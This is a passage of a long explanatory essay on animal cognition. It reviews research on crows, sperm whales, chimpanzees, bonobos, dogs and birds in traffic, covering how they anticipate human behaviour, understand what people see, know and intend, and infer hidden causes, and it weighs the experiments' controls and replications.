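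On the Seattle campus, according to The New York Times' *If you think you can hold a grudge, consider the crow* (2024), scolding peaked about seven years after the trapping, when around half of the crows Marzluff met joined in. It then declined slowly until, about 17 years after the trapping, he walked in the mask past 16 crows and all of them ignored him. Crows live about a dozen years at most, so the birds still scolding toward the end had probably never seen the caveman harm a crow. They had learned from other crows a warning that was by then out of date and included no information about nets, leg bands or research on crows.

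### Sperm whales and whalers

Learning from others may also have saved sperm whales from harpoons, at least for a while. In the nineteenth century, American whalers searched the North Pacific in sailing ships, rowed up to any whales they sighted and threw harpoons by hand. Whitehead, Smith and Rendell (2021), in *Adaptation of sperm whales to open-boat whalers*, analysed digitised logbooks covering 77,749 days at sea, including 2,405 days with sperm whale sightings. The strike rate, or number of whales harpooned per day with sightings, fell by about 58% within the first few years of whaling in a region and then levelled off.

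The first whalers to reach the North Pacific don't seem to have been much better at their job than the crews who arrived about five years later. In other oceans, the first group processed 0.80 whales per day with sightings and the later group processed 0.77.

The strike rate could also have fallen without any whales learning if whalers killed the easiest ones first, such as the sick, the young or mothers defending calves. Whitehead and colleagues modelled this, but the resulting decline was too gradual to match the logbooks. For even a moderately good fit, 2.2% of whales had to be so vulnerable that whalers harpooned every one they sighted, while each of the rest had a 1.6% chance per sighting. Such a sharp division is implausible in a real population.

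That leaves learning, either from a whale's own encounters or from other whales. Female sperm whales and their young live in stable units of about ten, and two units commonly travel together for a week or two. If each unit had to learn from its own encounters, the share of units with any experience after T years of whaling would be

1 − e^(−365sT),

where s is the rate at which whalers sighted a given group, which the researchers estimated at 0.000313 per day. After 2.4 years this gives about 24%, which is too few experienced whales to explain the fall. Now suppose that an inexperienced unit copies an experienced one whenever the two are together. With groups averaging g = 21.75 whales and units averaging u = 10.5, the share of groups containing at least one experienced unit would be

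1 − e^(−365sT·g/u),

or about 43% after 2.4 years. This model accounted for about 40% of the variation in strike rates, against 28% both for learning within units and for the early loss of vulnerable whales.

The evidence for copying is indirect, since it comes from which curve fits best, and nobody watched one whale learn from another. Whitehead and colleagues accept that a mixture of the other explanations might also produce a steep fall. But copying alone fits better than any other single explanation, and this remained true when they varied the assumptions about group sizes and sighting rates.

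According to whalers, the whales learned to warn each other, attack boats and flee, especially upwind, where a boat under oars or sail would struggle to follow. The most useful change may have been to stop using their defence against killer whales, their worst enemy until then. Sperm whales respond to killer whales by gathering in a slow group at the surface and fighting with their jaws and tails, which would make them easy to harpoon from a rowing boat.

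These tactics were of little use once whalers had engines, because a powered ship can follow a whale upwind. According to Whitehead and Shin (2022), in *Current global population size, post-whaling trend and historical trajectory of sperm whales*, larger powered ships with harpoon guns began hunting sperm whales in the early twentieth century, and hunting peaked between 1950 and 1970. They estimate that there were about 1.95 million sperm whales before commercial whaling and about 845,000 in 2022, after a slight recovery, though they warn that both figures are very uncertain. Nothing the whales did stopped the decline, but the catch figures don't show whether they kept to their old tactics or tried new ones.

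Mechanised whaling may have destroyed knowledge as well as killing whales. *Integrating cultural dimensions in sperm whale (Physeter macrocephalus) conservation* (Eguiguren, Avila and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothesis that the loss of experienced whales helped to keep sperm whale birth rates low in the eastern tropical Pacific for some 15 years after the hunt ended. McComb made a similar point about elephants, telling National Geographic that they live alongside people very well by avoiding danger, but can't adapt fast enough to something like a big increase in poaching or the use of automatic weapons.

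### Disabling snares and exploiting traffic lights

Chimpanzees at Bossou, in Guinea, have tried to break the snares that people from a nearby village set in the forest. Snares injure chimpanzees at many sites across Africa, but hardly any of the Bossou chimpanzees have such injuries, even though they live very close to the village. In 2011 Gaku Ohashi and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported six attempts to break a snare, two of them successful. Five males, adult and juvenile, had taken part, and the researchers suggested that the habit had passed down through the group.

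A snare of this kind is a wire loop held under tension by a bent stick, and the chimpanzees tended to shake the stick and leave the wire alone. They may have understood how the trap works, but it could equally be a habit that survived because chimpanzees who grabbed the wire got hurt. Six sightings are too few to decide. A snare with a different trigger would be a better test, just as a different latch would have been for Morgan's terrier. Either way, a chimpanzee can disable a snare without knowing who set it or that hunters usually set snares for other animals.

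Other animals have learned to profit from human habits. Greater honeyguides, African birds that eat beeswax and larvae, lead people to bees' nests and respond to the particular call that honey hunters use in their area. *Social information about others' affective states in a human‐altered world* (Hahn, McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how wild cockatoos in Sydney learned to open household bins and residents found ways to keep them out, which could become an arms race. Male sperm whales in Alaska, whose species people once hunted, take fish off fishing lines and appear to have learned this from each other.

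In a 2025 paper in Frontiers in Ethology, the zoologist Vladimir Dinets described a young Cooper's hawk he had watched hunting on a street in New Jersey. Small birds came to eat crumbs in front of a house where a family often had dinner outside. When a pedestrian pressed the button at the nearby crossing, a signal sounded and the red light lasted 90 seconds instead of 30. The line of waiting cars then grew long enough to reach a small, dense tree further up the street. When the signal sounded, the hawk flew to this tree before the cars reached it. It waited for the line to form, flew low along the pavement behind the cars, and then crossed between them to attack the birds.

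To do this, the hawk had to know the layout of the street very well and to have learned that the sound came before a long line of cars, which would give it cover perhaps a minute later. But a hawk could do this without knowing that the sound helps blind people cross, or that drivers stop because of a law. Dinets saw one hawk at one crossing, so we also can't say how many hawks could learn such a thing. The prediction is still remarkable, and most of the people in those cars probably didn't know that the signal affected the length of the queue.

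### Where the rules fail

Traffic is also where simple rules let animals down most often. Suppose that an animal flees whenever something threatening comes within a distance d, and needs a time t to get clear. A vehicle at speed v covers the distance in d/v, so the animal escapes only if

d/v > t, which is the same as v < d/t.

The rule always works below that speed and always fails above it. The animal gets little warning that it is near the limit, because it survives narrow escapes as well as easy ones.

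In 2015 Travis DeVault and colleagues showed captive brown-headed cowbirds, small North American songbirds, films of vehicles approaching at simulated speeds from 60 to 360 km/h. The distance at which the cowbirds took off stayed much the same as speed increased, most clearly between 60 and 150 km/h. Above 120 km/h, they generally took off when it would have been too late to avoid a collision.

A limit of 120 km/h is about 33 metres per second, so for these birds d/t is about 33. If a cowbird needs 0.8 seconds to get clear, for example, that corresponds to taking off when the car is about 27 metres away:

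- At 60 km/h, a car takes 1.6 seconds to cover the 27 metres, twice as long as the bird needs.
- At 120 km/h, it takes 0.8 seconds, and the bird only just escapes.
- At 180 km/h, it takes 0.53 seconds. The bird would have had to leave when the car was 40 metres away.

No ground predator of cowbirds runs at 120 km/h, so for most of the species' history the birds could safely flee at a fixed distance without judging speed. For vehicles, a better rule would be to flee when the vehicle is a fixed time away. An animal could in principle judge this from how quickly the vehicle's image grows, without knowing what a car is.

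Some wild birds seem to have partly adapted to fast traffic. In a 2013 paper, Pierre Legagneux and Simon Ducatez reported how close their car got to birds on European roads before the birds took off. The birds left earlier on roads with higher speed limits, but the car's actual speed made no difference, so they were apparently reacting to the road and not to the vehicle. They may have learned what cars are usually like in each place, or the ones that left late on fast roads may have died. Either way, the adjustment works only if drivers keep roughly to the limit. A bird that takes off when a car doing 50 km/h is 1.5 seconds away would have only 0.75 seconds if the car were doing 100.

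The two studies are hard to compare, though the cowbirds may seem worse off than the birds on the roads. The cowbirds watched a film in a cage, so they had no chance to learn the traffic patterns of a particular road. Neither group took account of the speed of the car in front of them, even though it determines whether a bird survives.

All of these animals predict people well without needing to know what a whaling fleet or a road is for. They may know, but this evidence gives no reason to think so. An animal that knows only that a rule has worked, and not why, can't foresee when it will stop working. How much a better understanding would help depends on the threat. A cowbird that could take a vehicle's speed into account could save itself by leaving a second earlier. But a sperm whale in 1960 that understood the whole whaling industry would still have had to surface to breathe, where whalers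 could harpoon it.

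## Whether animals understand what people see, know and want

A crow that scolds a masked man needs to know what he might do, but not what he wants. Understanding people's purposes takes some theory of mind, which has several parts. Suppose a keeper reaches under a cup for a grape. A chimpanzee watching her might understand that she can see the cup, that she is trying to get the grape, or that she knows the grape is there because she watched someone hide it. If someone has secretly taken the grape, the chimpanzee might also understand that she falsely believes it is still there. Researchers test these four abilities separately, and apes do much better on some than others.

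Premack and Woodruff (1978) began this line of research by showing a chimpanzee videotapes of a person with a problem, such as being locked up. Given a choice of photographs, the chimpanzee consistently picked the one that showed a solution, such as a key. But she was a single animal with language training, and *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (Tomasello, 2022) points out that she may just have associated keys with doors.

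In 1997 Tomasello and Josep Call concluded that there was no solid evidence that nonhuman primates understood anyone's mental states. New experiments changed Tomasello's mind, and by 2022 he described a general consensus that great apes understand others as agents with goals, perceptions and knowledge. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli and others have disputed what such experiments show.

### What a person sees

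In the early tests, chimpanzees begging for food from people failed to distinguish somebody with a blindfold over the eyes from somebody with one across the forehead. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) mention a similar failure with a person who had a bucket on his head.

They did much better when they had to compete with a person instead. In experiments Tomasello reviews, a person sat in a booth with a piece of food on either side. The chimpanzees had no preference when the person could see both approaches equally well, but when a barrier hid one approach, they chose the hidden one. In a harder version, the barrier always hid the chimpanzee's body, but the animal had to reach for the food through either a clear tunnel, where the person might see its arm, or an opaque one. The chimpanzees preferred the opaque tunnel. When the person was distracted, the same animals also preferred food they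 could approach silently. A rule such as "stay behind something solid" would explain the first result but not the other two.

Even chimpanzees don't show this skill in every setting. A low-ranking chimpanzee competing with a dominant one often goes for food that the dominant can't see. But Braeuer, Call and Tomasello found in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation* that whether chimpanzees do this depends critically on the space in which they compete.

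### What a person is trying to do

Call, Hare and colleagues (2004), in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, tested whether chimpanzees can tell a person who won't give them food from one who can't. An experimenter repeatedly passed fruit to a chimpanzee through a hole in a clear panel. On some trials he was unwilling to pass it, and teased the chimpanzee with the fruit, ate it himself or just stared at it. On others he was willing but dropped it, or tried to push it through a hole that was too small. The chimpanzee got no fruit in either case, but it begged and protested more, and left sooner, when the experimenter was unwilling.

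*Unwilling or unable?* (Völter, Lonardo and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the 12 chimpanzees begged and how soon they left, and each measure distinguished teasing from only one kind of inability. The chimpanzees begged significantly more from a teasing person than from one facing a blocked hole, but not significantly more than from a clumsy one. They left a teasing person sooner than a clumsy one, but not significantly sooner than one facing a blocked hole.

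Researchers have since repeated the test with capuchin monkeys, horses, dogs, Tonkean macaques and three African grey parrots, and all reacted differently to unwilling and unable people. Since so many species pass, the test may not require much understanding. *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’* (Canteloup and Meunier, 2017) reports that the macaques spent 35% of the time trying to grab a raisin from an experimenter who teased them, and 14% when she was unable to hand it over. But a shutter covered the hole when she was unable, and the monkeys could have grabbed less because they noticed it, whatever they thought of her. They also begged more from the unable person than from the teasing one, the opposite of what the chimpanzees did. Canteloup and Meunier suggest that the monkeys were working out their chances of getting food from her movements and the physical obstacles.

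Völter and colleagues ran the largest version, with 96 pet dogs in two experiments and a slice of sausage as the reward. The dogs stayed closer to a clumsy experimenter, whose sausage kept rolling back down a ramp, than to a teasing one. If they were responding to the experimenter's willingness, they should also have stayed near one who was willing but couldn't pass the sausage because the holes were blocked. Instead, they spent even more time away from her than from the teaser. But they sat or lay down more with the teaser than with either willing experimenter, so on that measure they did treat the two willing people alike.

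In the second experiment, one woman teased each dog and another was clumsy, and afterwards the dog could go to either. Only 47% of the dogs went to the clumsy woman first. When the two women pointed at different bowls, the dogs chose the clumsy woman's bowl 46% of the time, which is no better than chance. A person who had watched both women would probably have preferred the clumsy one. The dogs may have needed longer to form a preference, especially since both women had also fed them between the failed attempts. They may also have learned at home that they often get to eat dropped food, and reacted to the dropping without thinking about what the woman wanted.

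Other animals have failed similar tests of whether they judge people by their intentions. Tomasello describes an experiment in which chimpanzees showed no preference for a person who had spilled their juice by accident over one who had poured it on the floor on purpose. Nawroth and colleagues mention Asian elephants that showed no preference between a cooperative and an uncooperative person, although the researchers who tested them thought that the small sample and the methods might explain the result.

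A better test of intentions keeps the person's movements the same and changes only what came before. Tomasello reviews one in which a person sat on a stool feeding a chimpanzee, with a second bucket of food a few metres away. When the person stood up and turned towards the bucket, the chimpanzee usually rushed there first. But if a walkie-talkie had just sounded from that direction, or someone had thrown the person a clipboard that landed short, the chimpanzee tended to stay where it was. It apparently understood that the person was getting up for something else.

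Apes sometimes also seem to understand why a person does something in an odd way. Chimpanzees raised by humans copied a person who turned on a light with his foot, but not if his hands had been full. When researchers adapted the experiment to a choice of tools and tested apes raised by their own mothers, only the orangutans took account of whether the person had been free to choose. Growing up with people may therefore help chimpanzees understand them.

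### Begging from people who cannot help

Chimpanzees also seem to be poor at judging whether a person who wants to hand over food is physically able to. In *Do Chimpanzees Know What Others Can and Cannot Do?*, Vonk and Subiaul (2009) tested whether chimpanzees would use the visibility of a person's limbs to predict what that person could do. The chimpanzees did not do so spontaneously, or even after considerable training, and they performed at chance once the researchers had removed other cues that might have helped. As Goumas and colleagues describe it, the chimpanzees kept begging over repeated trials from people who had no use of their limbs.

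Goumas and colleagues consider the controls in that experiment sufficient, but not those in a similar one with wild North Island robins in New Zealand. The robins could steal food in front of either of two people. They were more likely to avoid the one whose limbs were visible, but only when the two people also differed in other ways, such as their apparent size or whether their faces were covered. The "incapable" person, whose limbs were hidden, could also have got up and walked over, so a robin had no good reason to feel safe.

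The chimpanzees' failure seems to conflict with their patience towards the experimenter at the blocked hole. One difference is that they could watch him try to push fruit through and fail. A person who can't use their arms makes no attempt, so the chimpanzee has to work out from the body alone what would happen if they tried. Recognizing that someone is trying to do something may not help much with that.

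### What a person knows

To understand what a person knows, an animal has to take account of what that person saw earlier. In one early experiment, which Kaminski and colleagues describe, two people pointed to different hiding places, but only one of them had watched somebody hide the food. Chimpanzees followed their advice indiscriminately. They again did better in competition. In a game with three buckets, if a rival chimpanzee had already had its turn, they avoided the food it had seen going into a bucket, because the rival had probably taken it.

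*Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) tested whether apes will tell a person something he doesn't know. Three male bonobos, Kanzi, Nyota and Teco, each watched someone hide food under one of three cups while a human partner sat opposite, behind a barrier. In some trials the barrier had a window, so the partner also saw where the food went, and in others it was opaque. Once the barrier was removed, the partner waited ten seconds, looked over the cups and wondered aloud where the food was. If he then found the food, the bonobo got it.

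The bonobos pointed more often, and sooner, when their partner had not seen the food being hidden. The odds of pointing were about 3.4 times as high (95% confidence interval roughly 1.5 to 8). The partner behaved the same way in both cases, so the bonobos could not have been reacting to a puzzled face. In a further test, Nyota pointed more for an ignorant partner than when nobody was there, which suggests he was not merely reaching for the food.

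Catherine Crockford had found that wild chimpanzees give more warning calls about a snake when others in the group don't know about it. In a report by Michigan Public (2025), she called the bonobo study a valuable contribution but said it would be nice to repeat it with more individuals. She said "at least two of three bonobos" showed the effect.

Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, thinks that rewards could explain the result. A partner who has seen the food being hidden always finds it, so pointing gains the bonobo nothing. A partner who has to guess between three cups finds it a third of the time, and pointing can raise this to nearly every time. A bonobo could learn when pointing helps it get food without thinking about what the partner knows. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign that the bonobos were learning during the experiment. Tauzin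 replies that the bonobos may have learned earlier that pointing generally gets food from people, and then learned in the practice trials that they didn't need to point when the partner had watched. He also tested many more apes on a task designed to be new to them. These apes did not adjust their pointing to what a person knew, although human infants did.

Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, accept that the bonobos were trying to influence their partner, but not that they thought of him as ignorant. They argue that a prisoner chained in a dungeon, with the key lying outside the window, would point to the key when a stranger walked past, despite having no idea what the stranger knew. Likewise, a bonobo that couldn't predict what its partner would do would have a reason to point. To show that apes understand ignorance, researchers would need to find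 that apes expect something particular from an ignorant person. For example, an ape should be surprised if such a person found food at the first attempt among fifty hiding places. In their *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), Townrow and Krupenye agreed that their experiment alone could not rule out this explanation, and endorsed the proposed test.

### What a person falsely believes

An animal that understands false beliefs can predict that someone will look for food in the wrong place. This is harder than recognising ignorance, because the animal must keep the person's mistaken belief separate from its own correct one. When Kaminski and colleagues tested knowledge and false belief in the same kind of competitive game, six-year-old children understood both, but chimpanzees understood only knowledge. Krachun, Carpenter and colleagues note in *A New Change-of-Contents False Belief Test* that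 chimpanzees had also consistently failed false belief tests in the few earlier studies that compared them with children.

Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) used a less demanding test in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*. They adapted it from a test for infants that only measures where the subject looks, and gave it to 41 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. The apes watched a person who believed an object was in a certain place, though they knew it was no longer there. All three species tended to look at that place before he acted, as if they expected him to go there.

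Tomasello, one of the researchers, still regards the question as open. He argues that a glance can show what an ape expects the person to do, but not that the ape compares the person's belief with the real situation and recognises the belief as wrong. He also writes that apes have consistently failed tests in which they have to act on somebody's false belief. This claim is hard to reconcile with *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017), which he co-wrote and in which apes had to help a person.

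Apes may at least be able to keep something unreal in mind alongside reality. Antonio Osuna Mascaró, one of the experts quoted by the Science Media Centre España in 2026, thought an experiment with Kanzi had shown that a bonobo can keep track of imagined states. But Kanzi was only one animal and had an unusual upbringing.

### Whether rules about behaviour are enough

An ape can't observe a mental state directly. It has to infer one from something visible, such as a face turned towards food, and then use it to predict what the person will do:

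visible cue → mental state → predicted action.

A sceptic can propose that the ape attributes no mental state and instead follows a rule leading straight from the cue to the action. In the false-belief test, for instance, the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" predicts the same glance as an understanding of belief. Removing the cue, the kind of control that exposed Clever Hans, can't distinguish the two explanations. The ape would also lose its grounds for attributing the mental state, so it should fail on either account.

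Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk made the case for scepticism in their essay *Chimpanzee minds*. They argued that so close a relative need not think about minds as humans do, though many people assume it does, because some bats echolocate although their closest living relatives don't. They also suggested that people may be unable to avoid imagining the chimpanzee's mind as like their own. If so, researchers would tend to see an understanding of minds in an ape's behaviour even if there were none.

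The best-known proposal for telling the two accounts apart uses a see-through pair of goggles and an opaque pair. An ape tries both on, then chooses which of two people to beg from, each wearing one of the pairs. It has never watched anyone else in the goggles, so it can't have learned a rule about how their wearers behave. It can succeed only by using its own experience of seeing, or not seeing, through them. Povinelli's group tried a version with buckets that had see-through or opaque visors, and their chimpanzees failed.

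Tomasello gives most weight to a similar experiment in which chimpanzees competed with a person for food. Each chimpanzee first learned that it could see through one box's lid but not another's. The researchers then turned the boxes so that both lids looked opaque to the chimpanzee. The person looked in from the angle the chimpanzee had first used, and the chimpanzee tended to take the food under the opaque lid, which he could not see. It could have known what he saw only from having looked through the see-through lid itself. Kano et al. (2019) found a similar result by measuring where apes looked in a false-belief test.

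For apes, the evidence that they understand something about what people see and want is now fairly strong. A sceptic could say that the chimpanzees were using a rule that rivals take whatever is visible from where they are standing. But to apply this rule to the lid, a chimpanzee would have to use its own past experience to work out what is visible to someone else, which is much of what people mean by understanding that somebody sees. The sceptic would also need separate rules for the tunnel, the silent approach and the walkie-talkie.

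The failures still count against the view that apes have a general theory of mind. An animal that understood seeing as people do should not beg from someone with a bucket on his head, but an animal that relied on many separate rules might well have no rule about buckets. Perhaps apes have real but limited concepts, which they use mainly when competing over food. The evidence on ignorance and false belief still supports the rival accounts equally. Even on what people want, the evidence from dogs and macaques is weaker than the evidence from apes.

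### From one person's purpose to a joint project

In these experiments, one person pursues a purpose that lasts for seconds. *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* separates an intention in action, such as walking the dog now, from a prior intention, such as planning to walk it tomorrow. The chimpanzees that stayed put after the walkie-talkie call had understood a person's plan for the next few moments. Building a dam, by contrast, takes years, and thousands of people with different roles carry out a plan that most of them didn't make.

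Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) argued in *Understanding and sharing intentions* that understanding other people's intentions can't by itself explain human culture, since some apes understand intentions too. They proposed that the crucial difference is the human ability to share intentions, which lets two people pursue a goal as something they are doing together. If they are right, a chimpanzee might see that one man is holding a plank and another is hammering but miss that they are building something together.

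In the closest experiments, apes take part in a joint activity themselves. Apes will point to where a tool is when a person needs it to get food for them. But *When and how do non-human great apes communicate to support cooperation?*, a 2022 review, describes a version in which the person wanted the food for herself, and the apes no longer pointed reliably. In *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game*, experimenters suddenly stopped playing with 13 adult bonobos, and nine tried to restart the game on the first trial. The bonobos may have wanted their partner back, or just more of the game. *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) mentally represent collaboration?* reports mixed evidence on whether apes communicate to restore an interrupted collaboration.

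None of these experiments tested whether an animal watching several people understands that they are working on the same project, let alone one that involves plans and institutions. Tomasello's review of 25 years of research on apes doesn't describe such a test either. In a simple test, a chimpanzee might watch two people open a heavy box, one lifting the lid while the other takes out the fruit. If the second person then left, a chimpanzee that understood the division of labour should expect the first to wait or call for help, even though the first person's task was still to lift the lid.

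An animal that understood what a person sees, knows and wants would still be far from understanding a dam. A man pouring concrete may want only to finish before it rains, and a chimpanzee might recognize that goal. But as with the road at Bulindi, his actions may not show why the work is being done.

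## Whether animals infer hidden causes

A chimpanzee that watches a man build a concrete wall can see him making it, but one that arrives a year later would have to infer that somebody made it. Researchers have looked for this kind of inference mostly in crows and apes, using tubes, sticks and boxes.

A good test of whether an animal infers hidden causes introduces a change the animal has never met. The animal's first response matters most, because an animal that understood nothing at the start may get everything right after twenty rewarded trials.

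It also matters whether a cause is merely out of sight, like a person behind a curtain, or can never be seen, like gravity. The people who built the zoo chimpanzee's building are merely out of sight. Taylor (2020), in *Folk Physics for Crows?*, argues that researchers have too often tested whether animals understand gravity or force without first checking that they can infer a cause that is merely out of sight.

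### Raising the water

In one of Aesop's fables, a thirsty crow drops stones into a pitcher until the water is high enough to drink. Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery turned this into an experiment with rooks, which dropped stones into a tube of water to bring a floating worm within reach. Wild animals probably never do this, so a bird can't rely on an existing habit.

*Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement* (Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) tested six wild-caught New Caledonian crows, a species that makes its own tools. The crows had learned to drop stones down a tube to collapse a platform, but had never dropped them into water. They were then given a series of choices, with 20 trials for each, and the reward was a cube of meat on a cork. *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances* (Logan,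 Jelbert and colleagues, 2014) repeated the tests on other crows, with several changes.

| Choice | Jelbert and colleagues | Logan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Water or sand | 76% into water | 74% into water |
| Sinking or floating objects | 88% sinking | 85% sinking |
| Solid or hollow objects | 89% solid | 95% solid |
| Narrow or wide tube, same water level | No preference | 64% into narrow; four of six birds passed |
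| Narrow tube with too little water, or wide tube with enough | 87% into wide | 79% into wide; three of four birds passed |
| Tube with a hidden link to the food, or tube without | 49% into linked tube | 47% into linked tube; one of five birds passed |
| The same, with the link visible | Not tested | 44% into linked tube; no bird passed |

The crows' choices between objects look most like foresight. No crow in the first study picked a hollow object on its first trial. In the second, 15 of the crows' 17 first choices across the sand, floating and hollow tests were right. But Logan and colleagues offered crows solid and hollow objects of equal weight at the collapsing platform, where either kind would work. These crows, three of which had not yet done the water test, still chose solid objects 95% of the time. They may have preferred solid objects because these looked more like the stones they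 were used to. If so, their best result is not evidence that they understood water.

In a later experiment, researchers tried to remove such preferences by rewarding crows for choosing floating or hollow objects just before the water test. The crows did poorly in the test at first but learned to choose the right objects within 30 trials. *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop’s Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases* raises the possibility that the crows had a weak causal understanding, which the recent rewards had masked.

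The width of a tube matters because an object of a given volume raises the water by

rise = volume of the object / cross-sectional area of the tube.

In the first study, each block raised the water by 8 mm in the narrow tube and 2 mm in the wide one. The water started 12 mm too low, so a crow needed two blocks in the narrow tube and at least six in the wide one. The crows showed no preference, and dropped in an average of seven blocks when they used the wide tube. However, they had twelve blocks, so they could get the meat from either tube. Logan and colleagues gave their crows only four, enough for the narrow tube but not for the wide one. Four of the six birds came to prefer the narrow tube, and three of these switched to the wide tube when the narrow one held too little water.

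The second group did better, but probably by watching the cork. Across the two tests of tube width, only five of their ten first choices were right, the result expected from guessing. In the first study, too, every crow tested began by dropping at least three blocks into a narrow tube whose water was far too low to be useful. The crows learned to avoid this tube within about ten trials, but a person who understood displacement would not have needed those trials.

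In the U-tube test, meat floats in a tube too narrow for stones, between two wider tubes. A hidden link under the table connects the middle tube to one of the wide ones, so stones dropped into that one raise the water in both. An animal that learns purely by association should pass, because coloured markers show which wide tube works, but one that believes stones raise only the water they fall into might be baffled. The crows did no better than chance, and Eurasian jays had also failed.

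Jelbert and colleagues suggest that the crows may have failed because they had some causal understanding, which stopped them from learning a rule that made no sense to them. *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types* (Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues, 2011) offers some support. Its crows learned to choose the right objects when these physically brought the food closer, but not when the link between object and food was arbitrary. Still, this explanation is somewhat suspect because it counts both passing the easy tests and failing the hard one as evidence of understanding. Jelbert and colleagues accept that the crows may instead have had trouble watching two places at once.

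When Logan and colleagues moved the tubes further apart, one crow, Kitty, learned to use the connected tube. They then took away the coloured markers and uncovered the pipe under the table. If Kitty had inferred that there was a pipe, the task should now have been easier for her, but she and the other four crows chose at random. The crows rarely bent down to look at the pipe. Kitty had probably learned which colour brought food.

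Children don't always do much better. Most solve the U-tube by about the age of eight, but most of those who succeed have worked out which tube to use, and only some infer a hidden connection. The crows compare well with children of five to seven on the easier choices. The crows seem to learn quickly that certain objects make water rise, but not to understand enough to predict what happens in a new kind of tube.

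### A person behind the curtain

Charles Darwin once saw a dog bark at a parasol moving slightly in the breeze. He thought the dog might have reasoned that movement without an apparent cause meant a strange living agent was there. Human infants make a similar inference by ten months. When a toy flies out from behind a screen, they react more strongly if a toy train is revealed where the toy came from than if a person's hand is revealed there.

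Alex Taylor, Rachael Miller and Russell Gray tested in 2012 whether New Caledonian crows infer hidden causes. Jerry Coyne's *Do crows, like humans, have a concept of “hidden causal agents”?* (2012) describes the experiment and quotes the paper at length. Eight crows learned to use a stick to get food from a box next to a curtained hide, which required them to put their heads near a hole in the curtain. On three trials, a crow saw one person walk into the hide while another stood in the corner of the room. A stick then poked out of the hole 15 times, the person left the hide, and both people left the room. On the next three trials, nobody entered or left the hide. The stick poked out as before, and the person in the corner left. Someone out of sight moved the stick with a string.

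The researchers counted how often each crow stopped trying to get the food to look at the hide. After seeing a person leave the hide, the crows looked about as often as they had before the stick was introduced. When they had not seen anyone leave, all eight looked more often, and some gave up and flew off the table. Taylor, Miller and Gray concluded that the crows had attributed the stick's movement to a person in the hide, who might move it again unless the crows had seen them leave.

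Neeltje Boogert and colleagues proposed two explanations that do not require the crows to see the person as a cause. Seeing someone leave the hide might only signal to the crows that the poking is over. Or the crows might fear the person rather than the stick, and have learned that a moving stick means a person is nearby. In that case they still expect someone they can't see, but they don't think that this person moves the stick.

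All three explanations predict what the crows did. To tell them apart, researchers would have to replace the person with an arbitrary signal, such as a recording of church bells, or the stick with something harmless, such as a lamp.

| What the crow has grasped | Bells instead of the person | Lamp instead of the stick |
|---|---|---|
| The person moves the stick | Equally wary with or without bells | Little reason to be wary |
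| The person's exit means the poking is over | Warier when there are no bells | Little reason to be wary |
| The stick means a person is near, and people are dangerous | Equally wary with or without bells | Warier when nobody has been seen to leave |

*Clever crows or unbalanced birds?* (Dymond, Haselgrove and McGregor, 2013) makes the more basic objection that all eight crows had the trials with a person first. Animals sometimes become more sensitive to an unpleasant event as it is repeated, so the crows might have grown warier of the stick whatever happened in the hide. The usual precaution is to give half the animals the conditions in the opposite order. The conditions also differed in how many people the crows saw and where those people stood.

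Taylor, Miller and Gray's best reply concerns the first trial with a person. The stick was new and presumably frightening, yet the crows looked at the hide no more than usual. They became nervous only later, after seeing the stick several times. In *Clever crows may grasp hidden causes*, Servick (2012) reports Taylor's claim that the birds assessed the risk differently in the two situations, rather than simply linking sticks or people with danger. If the crows had not yet learned what a person's exit signalled, it is hard to see how it could have reassured them on that first trial. In answer to Dymond and colleagues, the researchers pointed to signs of habituation, the opposite of growing sensitivity. The crows' rate of looking did stay low across the three trials with a person.

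These replies are reasonable, but they are arguments about why eight birds, all tested in the same order, behaved as they did. A second experiment could make most of these arguments unnecessary. In *New Caledonian Crows and Hidden Causal Agents Revisited*, O'Neill, Linder and colleagues (2021) ran one with 14 crows in Germany. Four crows had the original conditions in the original order and four had them in reverse. The other six, in two groups of three, had the bells and the lamp. A motor moved the stick exactly the same way each time, and the experimenter who walked into the hide wore a ski mask and faked a limp so that the crows would not recognise him or her.

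The four crows in the direct replication looked at the hide 8.7 times a minute after seeing a person leave and 11.0 times when there had been no person. The difference was not statistically significant, either for these four crows alone or when O'Neill and colleagues pooled them with the four in the reverse-order group. Because the original effect had not appeared, the researchers could not interpret the results with the bells and the lamp. They concluded that their findings neither support nor refute the claim that these crows reason about hidden causal agents.

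That verdict is fair, but "failed to replicate" would be misleading on its own, because the replication could hardly have detected an effect of the original size. The original result depended on a rise from about five looks a minute to about seven. The replication found a slightly larger rise of 2.3, but with only four birds, the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.1 to a rise of 5.6. However, the original difference was especially clear on the first trial without a person, and on that trial the replication crows looked less often than on their first trial with one.

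O'Neill and colleagues also doubt that looks per minute are a good measure of caution. A crow that looks at the hide 6 times in 36 seconds scores 10 a minute. One that looks 5 times in 25 seconds scores 12, although it looked fewer times and went for the food sooner. Before the stick appeared, individual scores ranged from 0 to 20, a range that includes every score recorded afterwards. When the researchers instead timed how long a crow took to put its head in the danger zone, almost anything new made the birds slower, including a stick, a lamp and bells. The crows may have been responding to change of any kind.

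Other differences might also have mattered. The German crows had lived in captivity for about four years, and half of them had been caught young and were fairly relaxed around people. The motor moved the stick unnaturally, which may have made a person seem an unlikely cause. The researchers also covered the box with a cloth to keep the crows away from the food until the poking was over, then pulled the cloth off with a long string from out of sight. This meant the second person no longer had to be in the room, but it also showed every crow something moving with nobody visible.

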